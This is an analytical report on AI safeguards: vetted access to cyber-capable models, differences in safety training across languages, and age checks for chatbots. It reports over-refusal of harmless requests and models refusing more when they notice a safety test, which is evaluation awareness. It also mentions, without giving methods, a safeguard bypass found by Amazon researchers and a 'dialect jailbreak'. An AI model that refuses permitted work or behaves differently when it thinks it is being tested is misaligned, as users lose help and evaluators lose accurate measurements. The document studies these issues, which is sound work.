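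After admission, OpenAI monitors use and holds customers to the approved purposes they have attested to in writing. Since September 1 it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI's contract terms require customers to cover third-party claims arising from any use of their access that breaks the rules, without the usual limits on their liability. A bank can bear this liability more easily than a freelance researcher can. Anthropic's verification programme has required members to let the company retain their data, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. OpenAI acknowledges in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse.

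Appeals are the least developed step. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a rejected applicant learned that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The applicant had already tried four or five times, because the page kept prompting another attempt. This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may since have changed the process. Anthropic mentions appeals as one reason its staff may view identity records, which the outside firm Persona holds.

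### Whom the companies have admitted

Anthropic launched Glasswing with 12 organisations, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It announced at the time that over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also had access. In June it added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among their industries, and says that for most partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

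That makes roughly 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimates that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include the number of Daybreak members, so nobody can make the same calculation for it. Daybreak is easier to enter in one respect, because individuals can apply. It is also partly a response to complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

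OpenAI used the programme again for GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it classes as critical cyber capability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Daybreak customers got it first, on September 3, with ordinary subscribers to follow. OpenAI's launch announcement says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company will loosen the safeguards through Daybreak. The two companies therefore use much the same design, in which the public gets a very capable model with restricted cyber functions and vetted defenders get more of those functions.

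### The case for a head start

Software has always had undiscovered weaknesses, and most go unexploited because finding them takes skill and time. A model that finds them quickly and easily removes that protection for everyone. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers need only one weakness that works, while defenders have to repair all of them and get the repairs installed. Giving defenders the model first lets them find and fix the easily found weaknesses before anyone can exploit them.

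Early results support the first half of this argument. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 weaknesses of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, although only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

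Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source weaknesses to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed weaknesses. It notes that many of the reports were recent and that it probably missed some of the patches. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked the company to slow down.

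This is a serious problem for the argument, because attackers can still exploit a weakness that defenders know about but haven't repaired. It also suggests that much open-source software would benefit little from more access to the model without more people to write and check repairs. By contrast, companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 weaknesses in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Some of the benefit of AI for defence evidently doesn't require a restricted model.

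None of these figures measures how many attacks were prevented. Attackers might never have exploited a repaired weakness, or they might have used it to break into a power grid.

### How long the head start lasts

Like the biology filter, vetted access loses its value once attackers can switch to a similar model. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far such models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 70 short security tasks and a set of simulated company networks. The main network exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

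| Open-weight model | Test | Closest result from a closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

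AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network exercise suggests that its lag on long tasks is longer than the current 4 to 7 months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The open models also cost less to run. A full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

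The estimate is based on open models that matched closed ones released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April with some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open models will repeat them. If the same lag holds, an open model should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

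The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3's developer had planned to release the weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview came out. The result is therefore compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months or a longer one.

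How much time an organisation gains depends on more than the lag:

H = L − w − r

where H is the head start it can use, L is the restricted model's lead over models that anyone can download, w is the wait for admission, and r is the time it takes to repair a weakness and get the repair installed. Anthropic reports that an average serious weakness takes two weeks to patch. By convention, the finder then keeps the details quiet for about 45 days so that users can update, which puts r at about two months. If L is 4 to 7 months, Glasswing's first partners gained 2 to 5 months. The partners who joined in June had waited about two months and gained between nothing and 3. An organisation that never gets in receives the capability on the same day as the attackers, so w equals L and H is minus two months.

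In Cremieux's guest post on Fable 5, the anonymous biologist objects that Chinese models make any such regulation pointless, since it could delay access by less than a year. This objection is weak for cybersecurity, because the restriction is meant to give people time to repair weaknesses, and those repairs last after the delay ends. Each new generation of models also starts a new lead. The objection is stronger in biology because nobody can patch human bodies in a few months, though a delay might still leave time for other defences. AISI's test covers only cyber capability and doesn't estimate the lag in biology.

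### Who is left out

Much of the internet runs on code from small open-source maintainers, few of whom have a security team. Anthropic and OpenAI now both bring help to them. Anthropic scans their projects and supports Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet, which more than 30 projects had agreed to join, including cURL and Python. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits remove duplicate reports, reassess severity and write patches before the maintainers see the final work. This looks like the more useful kind of inclusion, since these maintainers lack time most of all. But it reaches far fewer projects than the 1,000 that Anthropic scanned.

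Hospitals mostly have to rely on their suppliers. Healthcare was one of the industries in Glasswing's June expansion, but a single hospital is unlikely to meet a standard based on attacks that affect 100 million people. Companies that sell software to thousands of hospitals might meet it. OpenAI has a similar indirect route. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, approved security firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. A hospital can get protection this way without applying for access, provided it can afford the product and has someone to install the updates.

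Independent researchers have a harder time getting access because they have no employer to vouch for them. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton (2026) describes how Claude Code refused to look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, while Mythos went only to those "hand-selected" by Anthropic. The October change to the verification programme should help people like him, but it may not help those who use Claude through another company's product. A reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, says that business teams can get verified access there but individual users can't.

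Professional biologists, the main group that Fable 5's filter still shuts out, have fewer ways to apply for access. In June, Anthropic said that approved biology researchers could use Mythos 5 through a separate trusted-access programme, Silicon Canals reported. On its current help page, Anthropic says only that it plans to consider ways to open access for dual-use biology on the Fable models, with eligibility and application details to come. A vaccine researcher without an invitation can therefore do little to get access yet.

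Governments outside the United States depend on decisions by American companies and, since June, by the American government. AISI has tested Mythos Preview. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were part of Glasswing's expansion, and The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating terms. Anthropic says it wants to extend the programme to many more countries, but one American company is still choosing whose power stations and hospitals get help first.

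### Nationality as a test: the June suspension

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

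According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company later established that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one.

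The government gives a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said the order had needed no review by other departments. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can check Anthropic's account more easily, because the company has described its tests in some detail, while Kessler said only that the government makes its own assessments.

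The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it sent a letter allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On June 30, after 18 days, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland). The company also promised the government earlier access for testing and quick notice of serious safeguard failures.

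Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. If the company is right that weaker models could do the same things, its customers got more false positives for very little extra protection.

Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting because a nationality rule excludes a security engineer at an allied country's power company and admits an American criminal. A company that can't verify its users' nationality has to guess or shut everybody out. The June 26 letter was in effect a concession, since it let a foreign engineer use Mythos 5 again if the right organisation employed them. Checking the individual and the employer more directly addresses the risk that a hostile government might work through its citizens, which is the best argument for a nationality rule.

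Even if the order was lawful, many of those it affected may have seen it as illegitimate. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order didn't follow one. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, criticised the use of private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but it said it didn't want such a process to "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

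### Verdict on vetted access

- Effectiveness: Vetted defenders have found thousands of serious weaknesses, and each repair lasts. The lead over open-weight models is probably a matter of months, and slow patching uses up part of it. Figures on attacks prevented, and on misuse by vetted users, are missing.
- Efficiency: Good where organisations can repair their own code quickly, and much worse where reports pile up with volunteers. Neither company's announcements give the cost of vetting or of the legitimate work that refusals delay.
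- Acceptability: Many defenders accept checks in return for fewer refusals. Weak appeals and unlimited liability are harder to justify, and the nationality order was unpopular even with people who favour government control. Surveys of applicants, including rejected ones, would help.
- Access: Access to the system is narrow, although the October tiers may widen it. Access to protection is much broader, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.
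- Equity: Large firms and American organisations came first. Help for open-source projects reduces the gap, but small hospitals, lone researchers and poorer countries still depend on others to pass the benefit on. Admission rates by country and size of organisation would show how far it reaches them.

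## Safety training in languages other than English

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and developers do most of it in English. As a result, it can treat people unequally without anyone intending it to. Someone who uses the same model in Thai or Arabic may get weaker protection from harmful answers, less help with harmless questions, or both. The most detailed study of this problem concludes that speakers of other languages consistently lose more helpfulness than English speakers, but its figures support this for only two of the four models tested.

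### Telling safety training apart from weak language skills

A chatbot's poor answers in Thai may come from weak Thai rather than from safety training. Suppose it gives useful answers to 90 percent of harmless questions in English and 70 percent in Thai. If the rates would have been 95 and 75 percent without safety training, the training lowered both by five points, and the 20-point gap between the languages comes from weak Thai. If they would have been 95 and 90 percent, the training lowered the English rate by five points and the Thai rate by 20. Testing only the finished model cannot distinguish these cases, because the results are 90 and 70 percent in both.

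Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore compared each model with an altered version that no longer refuses. Both versions answer the same question in the same language, so weak Thai should hurt them about equally. They define three quantities for a language L:

- Safety cost, C(L), is the share of comparisons in which a judge finds the version without refusals more helpful.
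- Marginal safety cost is the difference from English, C(L) − C(English).
- Safety gain is the fall in unsafe answers, U(L) − S(L), where U is the percentage of unsafe answers from the version without refusals and S the percentage from the normal model.

Ordinary questions rarely trigger safety training, so Yoon and colleagues used harmless prompts that look sensitive, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). They took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 test items including the English originals. Four open-weight models answered them, and GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The researchers told it to judge only usefulness and to give no credit for refusing or moralising. To measure safety gain, they had GPT-4.1 judge the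 answers to a separate set of harmful prompts.

### The figures by language

The table gives the safety cost in percent, averaged over the three sets of prompts.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
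| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Average gap from English | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

The results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 fit the study's main claim in every language. Llama shows almost no gap on average, and with 300 prompts per language, differences of a few points could easily be chance. On Qwen3, English speakers fare worst when the model answers without reasoning first. The study's full table has another set of Qwen3 results, probably with reasoning, in which Chinese and Thai speakers fare slightly worse than English speakers. The table also adds French, where Llama has its largest gap (10 points), and Ukrainian, where Gemma has its largest (27 points).

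The name "safety cost" is a little misleading, because a safety cost of 50 percent means that neither version was more helpful overall. The two versions' shares add up to 100 percent, so Gemma's 17.5 percent in English means that the normal model won 82.5 percent of the comparisons. It still won about 61 percent in Thai, so on these prompts Thai speakers would on average be worse off with the version that never refuses. Part of the normal model's lead may exist because removing the refusals damaged the altered version, so the gaps between languages are more informative than the safety costs themselves.

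### Less protection, higher cost, or both

Yoon and colleagues say that most of the other languages suffer a "double penalty", with a smaller safety gain than English and a higher safety cost. In their published figures, this is true of nine of the 20 combinations of model and language in the table. For example, Llama gave unsafe answers to 15.2 percent of harmful prompts in Arabic, compared with 7.9 percent in English, and its safety cost was 4.6 points higher in Arabic.

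Other examples are much weaker. The normal Qwen2.5 model gave unsafe answers to only 3.2 percent of harmful prompts in Thai, about half the English rate. It still counts as giving Thai speakers less protection because its safety gain is 56.8 points in Thai and 59.4 in English. The gain is smaller in Thai because the version without refusals was also less harmful in that language. The share of answers that are still unsafe matters more to a user than the size of the reduction.

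Qwen3 may have a low safety cost in some languages because its safeguards don't activate, which leaves harmless answers intact but also fails to stop harmful ones. In Korean, its safety cost was almost 14 points lower than in English, and it gave unsafe answers to 10.2 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7 percent in English. In Thai, however, the unsafe share was the same as in English but the safety cost was still 12 points lower, so inactive safeguards can't be the whole explanation.

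Chinese speakers get about the same protection from Gemma as English speakers, with a safety gain of 77.5 points compared with 78.4, but at nearly twice the safety cost. Qwen2.5 also has a higher safety cost in Chinese, though the gap is smaller. This is a problem of efficiency as well as equity, since the English results suggest that a developer could get the same protection at a lower safety cost. On Llama, however, the safety cost was lower in Chinese than in English.

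### Worse answers without a refusal

Refusals explain much of the gap between languages on the hardest prompts, but much less of it on the easier sets. Gemma refused 22 of the 100 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard in English and 53 in Vietnamese. Qwen2.5 refused nine of the 100 XSTest prompts in both English and Korean, yet its safety cost was 34.5 percent in English and 52.0 percent in Korean.

The rest of the loss is in answers that look helpful. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a user asks how to test security cameras. The normal model listed 10 checks, while the version without refusals listed 14, including how to test the alarm connection and the camera's movement. When both versions answered, the judge most often based its preference on practical detail and coverage, followed by accuracy and clarity. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because a second AI produced it by reading the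 judge's explanations. A developer who measures the loss by counting refusals would miss this part of it, as would a user who never sees the fuller answer.

### Could the gap come from the method?

Bad translation is an unlikely cause. Automatic quality scores for the prompts differed little between languages. Chinese had the lowest score of the five languages in the table, but also the smallest gap on Gemma and Qwen2.5. Native speakers gave 50 prompts each in Korean and Chinese almost 4.8 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. When Yoon and colleagues translated answers back into English and ran the judge again, the average result changed by less than a point.

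The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, is also fairly reliable. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order on a subset of the answers, although the Korean gap shrank from 12.7 to 10.5 points. Three native speakers, of English, Korean and Chinese, each judged about 100 pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini about 77 percent of the time. When the human and the AI both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93 percent of the time. But no native speaker checked the judge in Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai. Answer length also explains part of the gap. Among answers of similar length, Gemma's average gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0.

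The altered version is a bigger weakness, because removing the refusals took almost four points off Gemma's average score on general tests in several languages. The loss was fairly even across languages, so it probably doesn't create the gap by itself. Yoon and colleagues also tried 300 ordinary prompts that shouldn't engage safety training. On these, Qwen2.5's gap vanished, as expected if safety training causes it. Gemma still had a gap of 6.2 points, which suggests that about a third of its original gap has some other cause.

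To avoid using the altered version, they trained two small models from the same starting point, Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9 percent in English and between 39.5 and 43.8 percent in the four other languages they could test. The result for the larger Qwen3 model is in the same direction, which supports the method. But the comparison doesn't support the headline claim, because the safety cost was highest in English, as one might expect when all the safety examples were in English.

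Most plausibly, the gap on Gemma and Qwen2.5 is real but smaller. This method requires access to the weights, so nobody can use it on the closed models behind most popular chatbots.

### Protection in other languages

The gap in protection can be far larger than any Yoon and colleagues found. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to four small open models. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English but only seven in Somali. Gemma 2 9B refused the most in Somali, at 60. This also puts people who don't speak Somali at risk, because a criminal anywhere can translate a request into Somali.

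*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, a model's internal activity usually still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model often doesn't refuse the harmful ones. Weak understanding of the language therefore doesn't fully explain such failures.

Government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps when they tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, especially outside English. Safeguards for private information were weaker in English than in several other languages.

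The same exercise gives a reason to be careful with AI judges. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge approved an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Similar errors could affect the safety gain that Yoon and colleagues reported, because GPT-4.1 labelled the unsafe answers and their native speakers checked only helpfulness.

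Models may also behave better in tests than in daily use. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Yoon and colleagues also used three of these models. Adding a notice of a safety test to the prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in these languages and 10.6 points in English.

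### Refusals of harmless requests

Garg and colleagues also found a disadvantage for Indian languages on harmless requests. Announcing a safety test raised refusals of ordinary requests by 4.4 points in the five Indian languages, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent, but by only 1.1 points in English. They counted any answer that gave no real help as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be weak answers.

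Other studies found different patterns. *TukaBench* (2026) found no clear gap in refusals of harmless prompts between English and six African languages, although the models gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either. Like Qwen3, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused most often in the language with the most safety training. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers requests to clean up hate speech, reports many more wrong refusals in Spanish than in Chinese.

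A gap in refusals between languages may not come from safety training. *PowerBench* (2026) cites Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese companies' models refuse questions about China's politics more often in Chinese than in English, which looks more like censorship than safety training.

### Dialect and stated identity

Differences also appear within English. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia and varied what the user revealed about himself. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race, refusals almost disappeared, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

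Their detailed counts make that label doubtful, because only 38 of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals were explicit. The others were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which may have little to do with safety. Gemma evaded 630 times for the user who said he was Black, compared with 116 times for African American English and 95 times for standard English, both without a biography. Most of the difference probably came from the biography rather than the dialect. The second model, from the Qwen family, never refused anyone.

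*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that dialect made only a small difference to how often models refused prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42 percent of prompts in African American English and 39 percent in standard English, and two other models almost never refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) likewise found that how often models wrongly refuse varies with the user's stated identity but depends mostly on the model.

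Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on whom the request targets. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a model refusing to produce stereotypes about Mexicans and then producing them about French people.

### What better training costs

Of the five languages Yoon and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 officially supports only Thai. It gave unsafe answers to 8.9 percent of harmful prompts in Thai, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 percent in the other four languages. Safety measures did not worsen its harmless answers any more in Thai than in English. This evidence covers only one language and one model, but it suggests that deliberate work on a language can improve protection without making harmless answers worse.

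It is difficult to get enough examples for safety training in languages other than English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replace the dangerous words in an English prompt with blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks in the new language. One set of words makes the prompt harmful, sometimes by referring to local groups or events, and another makes it harmless, so a model can learn the difference from nearly identical pairs. They released over a million prompts in 44 languages, and report that training on them improved resistance to attacks and reduced refusals of harmless requests. However, safety experts agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked, so a model trained on these prompts might learn to answer some requests that the experts would want it to decline.

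Neuwinger and colleagues also tested newer open models in 60 languages, with these results in percent:

| Model | Unsafe answers to translated harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 1.9 | 25.1 |

The newer version of Apertus is much safer than the old one but refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts. Qwen3.5 avoided this trade-off on this test, but it refused 17.0 percent of the harmless prompts in a second set.

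Three other training methods also seem to preserve most of a model's general ability. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports little loss in a 70-billion-parameter model after refusal training in 12 European languages, though smaller models did less well. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better safety, even in languages missing from the training data, and no loss of general ability. Models trained with the method in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) refused harmless requests about as often as the original model did. These checks rely on refusal counts and general test scores, so they could miss the thinner answers that Yoon and colleagues found.

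Good testing also needs people who speak the language. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough. Their annotators noted that a flat refusal can seem impolite in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which a translated English test wouldn't reveal. But speakers who help with a test don't necessarily control it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in that exercise Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis but didn't choose the models or define the measures.

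### Verdict on safety training across languages

- Effectiveness: Safety training prevents most unsafe answers in the languages Yoon and colleagues tested, and far fewer in Somali on small models. Evidence from real use, and on closed models, is missing.
- Efficiency: The same protection costs more helpfulness in some languages on some models. Newer models suggest that much of this loss is avoidable, but the price of native-speaker testing in dozens of languages is unknown.
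- Acceptability: Largely unmeasured. The studies rate answers and don't ask speakers of these languages whether they find the refusals, or the gaps in protection, tolerable.
- Access: Access to the system varies by model and language, and English speakers sometimes face more refusals. Access to protection is poorest in languages with little training data.
- Equity: Poor by the standard of equal treatment, since protection and helpfulness both vary with the user's language. The direction isn't always against speakers of other languages, and the evidence on English dialects is too weak for a firm verdict. Safety cost and unsafe answers by language, for the models people actually use, would settle much of this.

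## Checking the age of chatbot users

Companies and governments want chatbots to treat minors more cautiously than adults. But a company can't identify minors without checking everyone, and the checks that are hardest to fool usually reveal the most about the user. Researchers have measured how well software estimates age from a face, but those tests don't show whether a chatbot's restrictions on minors reduce harm to them.

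### Four ways to check an age

| Method | What the user reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth, true or false | A child can type any year |
| Prediction from behaviour | Nothing new, but the company uses existing chats and habits to judge age | Some adults use a chatbot much as teenagers do |
| Estimation from a face | A picture of the face, sometimes only for a moment | The guess can be wrong by several years |
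| Identity document | Name, face and exact date of birth | Some adults have no document, and thieves want copies |

Self-declaration is the easiest age check to defeat. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users can easily enter a fake age on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

Age estimation models analyse facial features such as skin texture and bone structure in a selfie. The software doesn't need to identify the person, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which reports on a test of these products funded by the Australian government. Two of the 13 companies in this part of the trial could run the analysis on the user's own device.

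Because the estimates are imprecise, a service with an age limit of 18 normally adds a buffer. It might let through anyone who appears to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for another form of proof. The buffer catches more minors, but it also means many young adults will have to provide that proof.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. The prediction is based on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override a date of birth the user entered, and it can change later, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies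 the safer version.

Since August, OpenAI has moved users it judges to be under 18 to a version of ChatGPT described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It should also avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Teenagers see no ads and get reminders to take breaks. If they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework, ChatGPT encourages them to work through it step by step. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

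An adult in the teenage version can keep using it without proving their age. To leave it, they start a check in their account settings with Persona, which also holds identity records for Anthropic's vetted users. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

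In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to the help page, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, while other users must check whether their account offers the option.

Verification also ends age prediction for that account. An adult who dislikes having their habits analysed for age can therefore stop it by giving Persona a selfie or a document, though many people would consider that the greater intrusion. A 16-year-old who fools the selfie check once also won't face age prediction again.

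### Character.AI's ban

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

One of the lawsuits came from the family of a user named Setzer, who had died. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day the family sued, in October 2024, the company introduced changes to block sexual dialogue with minors. A year later, it evidently thought filtering conversations wasn't enough.

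Character.AI's ban also needs an age check. According to Futurism, the company combines outside tools with its own software, which analyses users' chats. Child safety advocates praised the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages and whether the ban would address the wider harms of chatbots.

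Mistaking an adult for a minor does more harm under a ban than under content restrictions. An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager can still use a capable assistant with some subjects restricted, whereas one misclassified on Character.AI loses the main reason for using the site. But a ban protects correctly identified minors from anything the characters might say in a long conversation, including things a content filter would miss.

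### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors. Its age prediction wrongly flags 5 percent of adults as minors and misses 10 percent of minors. So 4.5 million adults must prove their age or accept the teenage version. Nine million minors get the extra protection and 1 million don't.

A third of the 13.5 million flagged accounts belong to adults. This share of false flags is much smaller than a biology filter's, because minors are common and weapon-makers are very rare, but it still means that 4.5 million adult accounts are wrongly flagged.

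Suppose the company makes the system stricter, so that it flags 10 percent of adults and misses 5 percent of minors. The change would protect another 500,000 minors and inconvenience another 4.5 million adults, or nine adults for each extra minor. That may be a good trade if each adult spends a minute taking a selfie. It looks worse if many adults have to send a passport, or if they give up and stay in a version of the chatbot that won't discuss what they need.

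The second check, which uses a selfie, also makes mistakes. If 2 million of the flagged minors try to pass as adults and the check accepts 5 percent of them, another 100,000 minors end up in the adult version.

OpenAI's real system may have been somewhat worse than the invented one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that the system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so this rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version, where they would still have the safeguards that apply to everyone.

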